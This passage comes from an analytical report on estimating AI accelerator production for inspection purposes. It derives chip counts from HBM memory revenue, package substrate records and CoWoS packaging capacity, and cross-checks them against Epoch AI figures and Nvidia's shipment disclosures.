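Total HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2025 can be estimated from Micron's revenue and market share. Micron said that its HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in August. Counterpoint put Micron's share of the market at 21 percent, according to Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin*. Dividing $2 billion by 0.21 gives $9.5 billion for the whole market, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the quarter.

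If the memory in a B200 costs $2,900, as assumed earlier for failed packages, HBM costs about $15 a gigabyte. At that price, the $9.5 billion bought about 630 million gigabytes, or 17.6 million stacks of 36 gigabytes, enough for 2.2 million B300s before packaging losses. Expressing the total in B300s makes the errors easy to compare, but it isn't an estimate of actual production because much of the memory went into other models.

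*Price* causes the largest uncertainty. S&P Global (2025) gives analysts' average price for Micron's HBM as $1.49 per unit. The unit is apparently a gigabit, which makes the price about $12 a gigabyte and the count 2.7 million B300s. An anonymous online guide, The Machine Behind AI, lists a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM3E at about $300, or a little over $8 a gigabyte, which would raise the count to 4 million. The guide is a weak source, but even the gap between $12 and $15 changes the count by a quarter. Buyers negotiate prices privately, and the average may not match what any one buyer paid.

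*Product mix* matters almost as much, because dollars are converted first to gigabytes and then to accelerators. At $15 a gigabyte, the same $9.5 billion would have bought enough memory for 3.3 million B200s.

The *market share* seems to cause less error in this quarter. If Micron's true share was 19 or 23 percent, the market was $10.5 billion or $8.7 billion, an error of about 10 percent either way. However, it is easy to use a share that doesn't match the revenue. Micron's fiscal quarter ended a month before Counterpoint's calendar quarter, and sales were growing fast. Shares of shipments also differ from shares of revenue. SK hynix cites Counterpoint figures that gave it 62 percent of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025 and 57 percent of revenue in the third. Dividing its revenue by 62 percent instead of 57 percent would make the market look 8 percent too small.

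Stockpiling is the remaining problem, since a company can buy memory months before using it. In January 2026 Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to its data-center business and guesses that HBM made up half of the raw materials in that portion. That comes to about $1.4 billion of HBM, enough for some 330,000 B300s. Epoch AI's range for the HBM share is 30 to 70 percent, which gives 200,000 to 460,000 B300s.

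Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia bought 30 percent of this stockpile in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest in the fourth. On that assumption, about 100,000 of the 2.2 million B300s in the example would have been only memory in storage. When Nvidia draws the stock down, an estimate of production based on memory sales is too low instead. Other buyers' stocks are harder to observe, and Epoch AI doesn't model the stocks of memory for Google's and Amazon's chips. Such stocks can be large enough to affect the whole market. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) listed inventory build-up among the reasons for slower HBM growth in 2026.

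Errors in single quarters partly cancel over a year, which is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more. Its quarterly estimates add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron has put the market at about $18 billion and $35 billion for those years, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. The figures agree partly because Epoch AI chose among its company-based estimates and checked them against these totals. Some of the quarterly revenue figures also come from Micron, so the comparison might not reveal a systematic error by Micron.

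### Supply in 2026 and the move to HBM4

In its first earnings call of fiscal 2026, Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow by about 40 percent a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028. That growth rate implies a market of about $49 billion in 2026, which now looks much too low.

The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, up 33 and 11 percent from the second quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. For Micron's fiscal quarter from March to May, S&P Global (2026) gives an analysts' forecast of $3.7 billion. Dividing each company's second-quarter revenue by its share from Counterpoint should give the same world total for all three, but the results differ.

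| Maker | HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Market share | Implied world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | $6.8 billion | 50% | $13.7 billion |
| Samsung | $6.5 billion | 33% | $19.8 billion |
| Micron | $3.7 billion (forecast) | 18% | $20.6 billion |

Starting from Samsung rather than SK hynix would make an analyst's estimate of memory, and therefore of accelerators, 45 percent higher. Bernstein may have missed about $3 billion of SK hynix's sales, or Counterpoint's market shares may be wrong. The shares also go out of date quickly. Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 percent in one quarter, and dividing its second-quarter revenue by the old share would give a market of $31 billion.

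When revenue estimates exist for all three makers, adding them up is safer than using market shares. The sum is about $17 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and, if Micron's revenue held steady, about $20 billion for the third. If the first quarter only matched the last quarter of 2025, at $11.2 billion, and the fourth matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $68 billion, almost twice the 2025 total.

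Another of Epoch AI's methods is no longer reliable. It estimated SK hynix's HBM revenue by multiplying the company's total DRAM revenue by HBM's share, which SK hynix gave as 40 percent for the last quarter of 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix's DRAM revenue was $55.3 billion, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Forty percent of that would be $22 billion, almost three times Bernstein's estimate, which is only 14 percent of the total. HBM's share has fallen mainly because ordinary memory has become so expensive. In January, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to rise 116 percent in 2026, with far smaller increases for HBM.

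The uneven switch to HBM4 makes revenue even harder to convert into a count of stacks. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Samsung was the first to complete Nvidia's approval tests, TrendForce reported in June, while technical problems delayed SK hynix's volume production until the third quarter. SK hynix now expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Each maker has therefore sold a different mix of the two generations in each quarter, so no single average price applies to all of them.

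The Machine Behind AI estimates HBM4 at about $500 a stack, against $300 for HBM3E. If that ratio is right, a given amount of revenue represents 40 percent fewer stacks of HBM4 than of HBM3E. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* expects the average price of HBM to dip in 2026 and then surge in 2027 as HBM4 takes a larger share. Analysts who convert 2027 revenue at 2026 prices would therefore overestimate the number of accelerators.

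Rubin uses HBM4 and Blackwell uses HBM3E, so an inspector with access to the makers' shipping records can separate most of Nvidia's Rubin memory from its Blackwell memory if the records give the customer and the memory generation. Both have eight stacks per package, so separating them hardly changes the number of accelerators, but the inspector learns how powerful they are.

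## What can the supply of package substrates add?

To count accelerators from packaging wafers or memory stacks, an inspector needs a number that changes from model to model. Substrates mostly avoid this problem because a conventional package has exactly one:

accelerators = substrates used × yield of the remaining steps

If a plant uses 1 million substrates and 98 percent of the packages work, it has made 980,000 accelerators, whatever their model. But factories also make substrates for many other kinds of chips, which makes it harder to count accelerators from substrate supply.

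### How a substrate is built

*Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration*, a survey by van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues (2026), describes how substrates are built. Manufacturers start with a core, a stiff sheet of glass cloth set in resin and coated with copper. They cover it with insulating film, drill tiny holes through the film and plate copper onto it in the pattern of the wires. The copper in the holes connects each layer of wiring to the one below. They repeat these steps to add more layers, then add solder bumps for the module to sit on. The wires are about 9 micrometers wide, too coarse to connect HBM to a logic die.

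The usual film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). Its maker, Ajinomoto, is a Japanese company better known for food (Digital Today, *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*). It has more than 95 percent of the market for the film used under processors, according to TrendForce.

The glass cloth keeps the package flat. Silicon expands less than copper and resin when heated, so a package tends to bend during soldering. Small packages can do without a core, but accelerators need a thick one that hardly expands. The preferred material is T-glass, a cloth from the Japanese company Nittobo. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* said T-glass was hard to replace, especially in the substrate cores of AI chips.

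A Blackwell package measures 81 by 75 millimeters, according to I-Connect007's *Inside the AI Hardware Boom*. That is about twice the estimated area of its interposer. The substrate has to support the whole interposer and leave room for the interposer's fine connections to spread out to the coarser ones on the circuit board. It also needs many layers to fit all the power and signal wires.

Large processors for ordinary servers need similar substrates. MarketPublishers' *Global ABF Substrates for Server & HPC Market Growth 2026-2032* reports that server substrates are more than four times the size of PC substrates and have more than 20 layers, over twice as many as PC substrates. At four times the area and twice the layers, a server substrate would need roughly eight times as much film as a PC substrate. Nvidia's Rubin substrates are larger than Blackwell's and have more layers, according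 to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026).

### One substrate per package

Design changes that make the other counts less reliable have little effect on a count of package substrates. Even if Rubin Ultra has two interposers and comes in versions with different numbers of memory stacks, each package still has one substrate.

Substrate records also cover some packages that CoWoS records miss. Intel's EMIB packaging puts silicon bridges inside the substrate, so a package can join several dies without an interposer. An accelerator built this way wouldn't appear in a count of CoWoS wafers, but it would still use a substrate.

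A module that the plant rejects before attaching it to a substrate wastes memory but no substrate. If 83 percent of early Blackwell packages worked, making 100,000 accelerators used between 100,000 and 120,000 substrates, depending on when the plant found the failures. An inspector would therefore need the yield after the substrate step rather than the overall yield, though the difference hardly matters when the overall yield is 98 percent or more.

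### What else uses substrates

The same industry also makes substrates for server processors, network chips and PCs. I-Connect007 reports estimates by a Taiwanese trade association and a research institute that put world sales of ABF substrates at $7.72 billion in 2025. It also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 14 million servers will ship in 2026, 3.7 million of them AI servers. Ordinary servers would outnumber AI servers by almost three to one, and AI servers usually contain ordinary processors too.

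An inspector can learn little about the number of accelerators from an industry total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the industry made 5 million accelerators in 2025 and that each substrate cost $200. Accelerators would account for $1 billion of the $7.72 billion total and other products for $6.72 billion. If the inspector knew the sales of other products only to within 10 percent, the amount left for accelerators could be anywhere from $330 million to $1.67 billion, enough for 1.6 million to 8.4 million accelerators. Hiding 100,000 accelerators would change the industry total by only $20 million, or about a quarter of 1 percent.

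Company accounts are not much better. MarketPublishers lists seven main makers of server substrates: Ibiden and Shinko Electric in Japan, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria. It names Ibiden as the largest maker of ABF substrates, and SemiMedia (2025) describes Ibiden as a key supplier to Nvidia.

Ibiden's *2026年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026), its results for the year to March 2026, gives sales of ¥243.3 billion for the division that makes package substrates. The results mention AI servers, ordinary servers and PCs, but don't break down the sales by use or give the number of substrates. Other makers may depend far less on AI. Kinsus, for example, gets only 5 to 10 percent of its revenue from AI, according to the website t.media.

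The mix can also change quickly. In September 2025, SemiMedia reported that Ibiden's demand from PCs and ordinary servers was stagnant, so an analyst might reasonably have credited any growth to AI accelerators. By May 2026, Ibiden had raised its sales forecast for the substrate division from ¥310 billion to ¥330 billion. Zafar's *Agentic AI Is Pulling CPUs Back Into the Spotlight* attributes the increase to ordinary servers and network switches. The extra ¥20 billion is about $127 million. At the invented price of $200, an analyst who credited it all to accelerators would overcount them by about 635,000.

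Package size doesn't distinguish AI accelerators from server processors either. SemiAnalysis lists the package of Intel's Granite Rapids-AP, a server processor, as 70 by 105 millimeters, which makes it about a fifth larger than Blackwell's.

Film and glass cloth are even less specific to AI accelerators. PC processors and graphics cards use both materials, according to heise online's *Chip carrier shortage*, and phone chips also use T-glass, according to Wccftech's *A Key Component For Smartphone SoCs Now Faces Prolonged “Double-Digit Percentage Shortage”*. Still, almost every maker of these substrates has to buy Ajinomoto's film, so a list of the company's customers might expose a substrate factory that a country hadn't declared. Inspectors could also look for a declared factory that bought far more film than its reported output required, although a small excess might be scrap.

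### What an order record adds

A substrate has to match the pattern of solder bumps on the module above it. One made for a B300 would be useless under a server processor, so the manufacturer presumably gives each design its own part number. An inspector who knows which part numbers belong to which products can count only the substrates made for accelerators.

The following example shows two quarters at an imaginary factory, with invented quantities. The accelerator and server processor have the dimensions of Blackwell and Granite Rapids-AP, and the PC substrate is about a quarter of Blackwell's size.

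| Part | Area of each | Shipped in first quarter | Shipped in second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 6,075 mm² | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Server processor | 7,350 mm² | 400,000 | 648,000 |
| PC processor | 1,500 mm² | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| **Total area** | | **9,585 m²** | **9,585 m²** |

The total area is the same in both quarters, but the number of accelerator substrates falls by half. An outsider who saw only the total would think nothing had changed. Knowing the customer wouldn't always help, since AMD, for example, sells both accelerators and server processors. Area is a realistic unit for this example because Ibiden uses it to describe its capacity, which it planned to raise by 150 percent between 2024 and 2027, according to SemiMedia.

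With the part numbers, the inspector can also compare substrates with the other two counts. Before losses, 600,000 Blackwell packages need 37,500 packaging wafers, at 16 packages each, and 4.8 million memory stacks. Suppose the packaging plant's records show only 4.4 million stacks attached, enough for 550,000 packages. The other 50,000 substrates might be in storage, or they might be under accelerators whose memory is missing from the records. The inspector could find out by counting the substrates in stock at the start and end of the quarter:

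substrates used = opening stock + deliveries − closing stock

If the plant started with 40,000 substrates and ended with 90,000, it used 550,000, and the counts agree. Orders alone aren't enough for this calculation, because a customer can cancel an order or receive it months late.

A chip designer may also buy the same substrate from several makers, and the inspector would then need records from all of them. The packaging plant's records of substrate deliveries should cover every supplier, which makes them easier to use. However, for CoWoS packages, that plant usually belongs to TSMC, which also keeps the records of packaging wafers, so the substrate makers' records are more useful as an independent check.

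### The shortage

Glass cloth has been the material in shortest supply. Wang's *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026* reported that, in November 2025, Taiwanese substrate makers expected the supply of T-glass to fall 10 to 20 percent short in 2026. By June 2026 the two largest suppliers of high-end cloth, Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, were short of capacity, and *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that the scarcest products would remain so through 2027. Nittobo has since added ¥20 billion to its expansion plans and now intends to raise its T-glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

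The evidence on film supply is less clear. In May, DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported that Ajinomoto was telling customers to expect a large price increase from the third quarter. But in June, Digital Today reported that the company said it could meet demand through 2030 and was putting expansion ahead of price increases.

Finished substrates are scarce too. In *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, Wang (2026) reported in July that supply would stay under pressure through 2028 because of demand for server processors as well as accelerators. According to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026), Ibiden announced on November 30 that it would invest another ¥171.5 billion in substrates for GPUs, but production won't begin until the fiscal year that starts in April 2030.

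The shortage is raising substrate prices, which makes it harder to estimate quantities from revenue. Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* forecast that substrate prices would rise 3 to 5 percent a quarter in the first half of 2026. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* reported further increases of 5 to 10 percent for the second half. If both happened, prices rose by 11 to 21 percent, and an analyst who converted revenue at the old price would overcount by the same percentage. Larger substrates also cost more, so revenue per accelerator can rise even if the price per unit of area doesn't.

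The shortage has some advantages for an inspector with access to contracts. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies have reserved ABF capacity through 2028 and are pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030. Their contracts may show, years in advance, roughly how many substrates they expect to need. But buyers who fear a shortage may reserve too much or build up stocks, so the inspector would still need to see deliveries and inventories.

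### Packages without a substrate

Nvidia is also developing a design that would break the one-to-one conversion from substrates to accelerators. TrendForce's *CoWoP* (2025) explains that in this design, chip-on-wafer-on-PCB (CoWoP), the interposer sits directly on a specially made circuit board, with no package substrate. If a fifth of accelerators switched to CoWoP, a count based on substrates would miss that fifth.

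Reports have disagreed about when this might happen. *Nvidia to adopt CoWoP advanced packaging for 2027 AI GPU* (Wang and Hsiao) reported in August 2025 that Nvidia would use CoWoP in a chip due in 2027. TrendForce, however, cited securities firms that thought Rubin Ultra was unlikely to use it, and said circuit-board makers were skeptical. In March 2026 Nvidia was still working with suppliers on the technology and had narrowed its circuit-board partners to three, according to Wang's *Nvidia narrows CoWoP PCB partners to three amid advanced packaging crunch*. I-Connect007 reported that one Chinese manufacturer, WUS Printed Circuit, is planning a site for research and pilot production. No accelerator seems to be in volume production with CoWoP yet.

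If a CoWoP design does enter production, inspectors could count its special circuit boards instead of substrates, though they would need to know how many accelerators each board holds. They should also be able to notice the change, because CoWoP still uses interposers, so packaging wafer records would imply more accelerators than substrate records do.

Glass-core substrates would complicate the count less, because each package would still have one substrate. Their core is a solid sheet of glass instead of glass cloth and resin, which keeps large packages flatter, but I-Connect007 reports that manufacturers are still testing them. Only an estimate based on sales of glass cloth would miss these packages.

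## How well do packaging and memory figures match known sales?

No one seems to have published an accelerator count based on actual packaging or memory records, so the method has not been tested directly. The closest substitute is the data set introduced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which compares the components that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon must have used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025 with the components available.

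Epoch AI starts with sales and estimates the components used, whereas an inspector would start with component supply and estimate the number of accelerators. A match therefore shows only that the sales and supply figures are consistent, not that an inspector with only the supply figures would get the right number.

### From sales to components

Epoch AI first estimates how many accelerators each company sold, mostly from revenue. For Nvidia, it uses comments from earnings calls to split revenue among accelerator models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, $10 billion of B200 revenue represents 238,000 accelerators at $42,000 each or 303,000 at $33,000, the two ends of Epoch AI's price range. Google's numbers come from its estimated payments to Broadcom, which arranges production of its TPUs, and Amazon's come mainly from a total that Amazon disclosed. According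 to Epoch AI, most of the resulting ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

The next step is to estimate when each accelerator's components were used. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts eight weeks, or about two-thirds of a quarter, before the sale. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. If Nvidia sold 900,000 accelerators between April and June, 600,000 of them would count toward packaging between January and March. For logic wafers, the assumed lag is ten weeks, measured from the finished wafer.

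Some accelerators use components but don't appear in sales because they are unfinished or unsold. Nvidia and AMD report their inventories at production cost, so Epoch AI estimates the number of these accelerators by dividing that value by the estimated cost of each model. The result depends on what share of the unfinished accelerators have reached packaging. Epoch AI assumes 70 percent for Nvidia, but another of its analyses assumes 50 percent.

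A complete B200 costs about $6,400 to make, of which the logic dies account for about $900. Suppose three-quarters of Nvidia's $8.8 billion of unfinished products were B200s. If 70 percent of those units were in packaging and the rest were loose dies, the inventory would contain about 970,000 accelerators in packaging and enough loose dies for another 420,000. If 50 percent were in packaging, it would contain about 900,000 accelerators in packaging and enough loose dies for another 900,000. Lowering the share from 70 to 50 percent hardly changes the number in packaging, because those accelerators account for most of the cost, but it more than doubles the number of loose dies.

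The other designers' stocks of AI chips are harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks AI accelerators could be 15 to 70 percent of AMD's inventory, which also includes ordinary processors. Manufacturing partners hold Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips, so the two companies' accounts don't show them. Epoch AI instead projects how many chips each company would receive in early 2026, since TSMC would have started packaging many of them in late 2025. It projects 390,000 for Amazon, give or take 30 percent.

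Finally, Epoch AI multiplies the number of accelerators by the components in each, adds an allowance for failed packages, and compares the total with its estimates of CoWoS capacity and the HBM market. Almost every input is uncertain, so it repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range that contains 90 percent of the results. This range doesn't cover errors that affect every run, such as an incorrect industry report of TSMC's capacity.

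The figures are consistent for 2025 as a whole. CoWoS demand exceeded the year's supply in almost none of the runs, and HBM demand did so in about 5 percent.

However, this is a fairly easy test to pass. Estimated CoWoS demand was 87 percent of supply, so the estimate could have been almost 15 percent higher and still fit. An estimate that was far too low would also have fit, leaving a larger unexplained remainder. The comparison can therefore catch a large overestimate of sales but not an underestimate, which would matter more to a government worried about hidden accelerators.

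### Running the calculation backwards

To estimate one designer's sales from packaging, an inspector would need to calculate:

accelerators sold = designer's packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield − increase in unsold stock

The count should use wafers started about eight weeks before the sales period. The number of packages per wafer again depends on the product mix. TSMC publishes none of these figures by customer, so errors in estimating a customer's share can distort the count. For example, if TSMC processed 645,000 wafers in 2025 and an analyst's figure for Nvidia's share was off by 5 percentage points, the count would be wrong by about 32,000 wafers, or 516,000 Blackwell packages.

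In at least one public example, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS wafer allocations in early 2025 to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 to 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators that year. Epoch AI's researchers first thought this was too low. Their *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million by the end of 2025, about 2 million of them during the year. They based this on satellite images of two large data centers, Amazon's statements and a guess at the share of all Trainium2s at those sites.

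In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that just over 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI now assigns about 300,000 of these to 2024 and 1.1 million to 2025. The 2025 figure is at the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range, but the match is somewhat circular because Epoch AI bases the split partly on another firm's estimates of package production. Still, the total alone shows that the estimate of 2 million for 2025 was much too high. Packaging allocations gave a more accurate estimate than observations of data centers, though this is only one product and Morgan Stanley's forecast could have been right partly by luck.

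### What other analysts found

Epoch AI also compares its estimates of CoWoS use with figures from the investment bank JP Morgan and the research firm Global Semi Research.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI's estimate, wafers | Outside estimate, wafers | Epoch AI relative to outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | 3% lower |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | 9% higher |
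| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 6% higher |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | 27% lower |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | 16% lower |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | 1% higher |

The gap for Google could be partly due to JP Morgan's figure covering all of Broadcom's wafers, including those for Meta's AI chips. But Meta spent only about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, roughly 12 percent of Broadcom's revenue from custom AI processors. If Meta's chips used 12 percent of the 70,000 wafers, they would account for about 8,400, less than half of the 19,000-wafer gap. The rest must come from other customers, different assumptions or an error in one of the two estimates.

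For memory, TrendForce estimated that Nvidia used 68 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, AMD 10 percent, Google 9 percent and Amazon 8 percent. Epoch AI's figures, in the same order, are 69, 7, 8 and 6 percent. The two estimates differ by at most 3 percentage points for any one company, but TrendForce's leaves 5 percent of the market for everyone else and Epoch AI's leaves 10 percent. In a $35 billion market, those remainders are $1.75 billion and $3.5 billion.

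It is hard to know how independent these outside estimates are, although Epoch AI calls them independent. SemiWiki, an industry website, put AMD at 8 percent of CoWoS demand and Google at 13 percent, almost the same as the shares Epoch AI estimated. But Epoch AI took its figures for total CoWoS capacity largely from SemiWiki, so an error in the total could affect both sets of shares.

JP Morgan doesn't publish its method. The close match for Nvidia is much better evidence if the bank's analysts learned the allocations from TSMC's suppliers than if they worked back from Nvidia's revenue. In the second case, the match mainly shows that two teams made similar calculations. The disagreement over Google at least suggests that neither team copied the other.

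### What Nvidia says it shipped

Nvidia's shipment figures are a better check because they don't depend on an analyst's guess about prices. In October 2025 Nvidia put its shipments to date at 4 million Hopper packages and 3 million Blackwell packages (converted from a count of dies). Both figures exclude China. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

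Epoch AI's combined total of 6.84 million packages is only 2 percent below Nvidia's 7 million, but that is because two errors partly cancel. Its Hopper figure is 8 percent too high, and its Blackwell figure is 15 percent, or 460,000 packages, too low. Blackwell is the better test of the model, because Epoch AI took Nvidia's disclosure into account when it chose its Hopper prices.

The comparison with component supply would probably not have revealed this. At 16 packages per wafer, 460,000 Blackwell packages need about 29,000 wafers. Epoch AI could not attribute 13 percent of 2025 CoWoS supply, or about 84,000 wafers, to the four designers, so the missing packages would have fit easily within that unattributed supply.

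### Chips that Nvidia made but didn't sell

Even a perfect count of packages would differ from sales when a company can't sell chips it has made. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker Hopper model, for China to comply with earlier US export rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export it, and Nvidia was left with stock that chief executive Jensen Huang said "cannot be sold or repurposed", according to Fortune (2025).

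Nvidia wrote down its H20 inventory by $1.9 billion. Epoch AI divided this by the cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 accelerators, which agrees with separate reports of the number affected. In the quarter when the rule changed, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 products, according to The Decoder. At Epoch AI's average price of about $11,400, that is roughly 400,000 accelerators, so the written-down inventory was larger than that quarter's sales.

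The $4.5 billion total charge reported by Computer Weekly also covered Nvidia's commitments to buy more parts, so an analyst who treated it all as finished H20s would overcount them, at about 1.5 million. A write-down doesn't destroy the chips, so an inspector would still have to find out where they were. Game Industry Library (2025) reported that Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under license by late October 2025, or around 4,400 at the same price.

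A company may also sell chips after writing them off. AMD took an $800 million charge on its own model for China, the MI308X, then reversed $360 million of it when it received licenses and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI leaves those later sales out of its production estimate because it has already counted the chips in the write-down.

The H200 shows how long a chip can wait between packaging and sale. In Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), unnamed sources said Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, including about 100,000 combined with an Nvidia processor, and planned to offer them to Chinese customers. At a manufacturing cost of $3,480 each, they account for about $2.45 billion of Nvidia's $8.8 billion of finished goods. An analyst who assumed the $2.45 billion was B200s would count only about 380,000 accelerators.

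Nvidia sold some Hoppers to China in 2026, but far fewer than it had in stock. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that licensed sales came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and that interim chief executive Colette Kress then said shipments had stopped. At the planned price of about $27,000 each, those sales would be roughly 89,000 H200s, or an eighth of the stock. Sales in earlier quarters were probably small. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that a US official said in July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers. The remaining H200s may still be in storage, or Nvidia may have sold them elsewhere.

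Allowing for an eight-week lag would not match packaging to sales for chips like these. A packaging count would put all 700,000 in 2025 or earlier, but they might be sold in 2026, in 2027 or never. To reconcile the packaging count with sales, an inspector would need to know how many of each model were in stock at the start and end of the period.

Annual figures are more reliable than quarterly ones, partly because timing errors within a year don't change the annual total. For example, Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia finished 45 percent of the H200s, or 315,000, in the third quarter of 2025. If Nvidia actually finished half of those in the second quarter, both quarterly figures are wrong by about 158,000. Epoch AI also has to spread sales across calendar quarters, because Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month later, and errors in that step have the same effect.

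Annual totals still have errors at the start and end of the year. Nvidia's inventory figure for the end of 2025 is from late January 2026, so it includes some components that Nvidia's suppliers used in January. Epoch AI counts them in 2025 and acknowledges that this may make its fourth-quarter estimate too high.

Orders are an even less reliable guide to timing than inventories. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The increase suggests Nvidia expects to make many more accelerators, but an analyst who counted the commitments as production would include chips that hadn't been made yet.

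### The scarcest input

Each count also limits the others, because a factory can't finish an accelerator that lacks a part. The following example uses invented quantities for a quarter in which a company makes only B200s. It ignores failed packages and assumes nothing was left over from the previous quarter.

| Input | Available | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good logic dies | 2.4 million | 2 | 1.2 million |
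| Packaging wafers | 62,500 | 1/16 | 1 million |
| HBM stacks | 6.4 million | 8 | 800,000 |
| Substrates | 900,000 | 1 | 900,000 |

The company can make at most 800,000 accelerators because it then runs out of memory. It will have enough dies left for another 400,000 and enough substrates for another 100,000, and it can store both for later. It can't store packaging capacity, so it loses whatever it doesn't use during the quarter.

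If the company declares 900,000 accelerators, either it obtained another 800,000 memory stacks or the declaration or one of the records is wrong. If it declares only 650,000, then 1.2 million stacks are unaccounted for. They could be in a warehouse, in failed packages, or in 150,000 undeclared accelerators. The mismatch doesn't show which, but it gives an inspector reason to check the memory stock and the scrap records first.

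The scarcest input can change within a year. Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory was the main bottleneck after that. A rough calculation from its supply figures gives the same result. The calculation assumes that all the supply went into one accelerator model, with 16 packages per wafer and memory at $15 a gigabyte.

| Quarter | Model | Packaging capacity was enough for | Memory was enough for |
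|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | B200 | 2.0 million | 2.3 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | B300 | 3.2 million | 2.6 million |

Estimating fourth-quarter production from packaging capacity would therefore give more chips than the memory supply could support. But this result depends on the memory price. At $12 a gigabyte, there would have been enough memory for 3.2 million B300s, and neither input would have been clearly scarcer.

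### What is left over

An inspector can also subtract all known uses from the supply. A sudden change in the amount left over, called the residual, can reveal a buyer that no one was tracking. For example, Epoch AI's HBM residual jumped in late 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before new US export controls.

The residual is much less precise than the figures it comes from. In 2025 the four designers used about 561,000 of 645,000 CoWoS wafers, which leaves a residual of 84,000. If they used 5 percent more than that, the residual would be 56,000, a third smaller. Most of the residual probably has an innocent explanation, such as idle capacity.

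Secretly making 100,000 B200s would take about 6,400 packaging wafers and $290 million of HBM. Each amount is about 8 percent of the corresponding residual for 2025, too little to notice without knowing how the rest of the residual was used. TrendForce's and Epoch AI's estimates of the HBM left for other buyers differ by $1.75 billion, six times the value of the memory in those 100,000 accelerators. To find the accelerators, an inspector would need the suppliers' records of who received each shipment.

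## Are these records better than wafer records?

Epoch AI estimated that the four big American designers accounted for about 10 percent of advanced logic wafers, 87 percent of CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of HBM by value in 2025. These shares are the main argument for counting packages and memory, because an analyst who works from totals has to subtract far more from the wafer total than from the other two.

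The small number of firms involved is a weaker reason to prefer these records over wafer records than the proposal suggests. TSMC does nearly all CoWoS packaging, but it also makes about 90 percent of advanced logic wafers, so wafer production is almost as concentrated.

### How large are the shares?

Epoch AI has published two sets of shares. The 10, 87 and 90 percent come from its methodology. A shorter analysis gives about 12 percent for logic wafers and more than 90 percent for both CoWoS and HBM.

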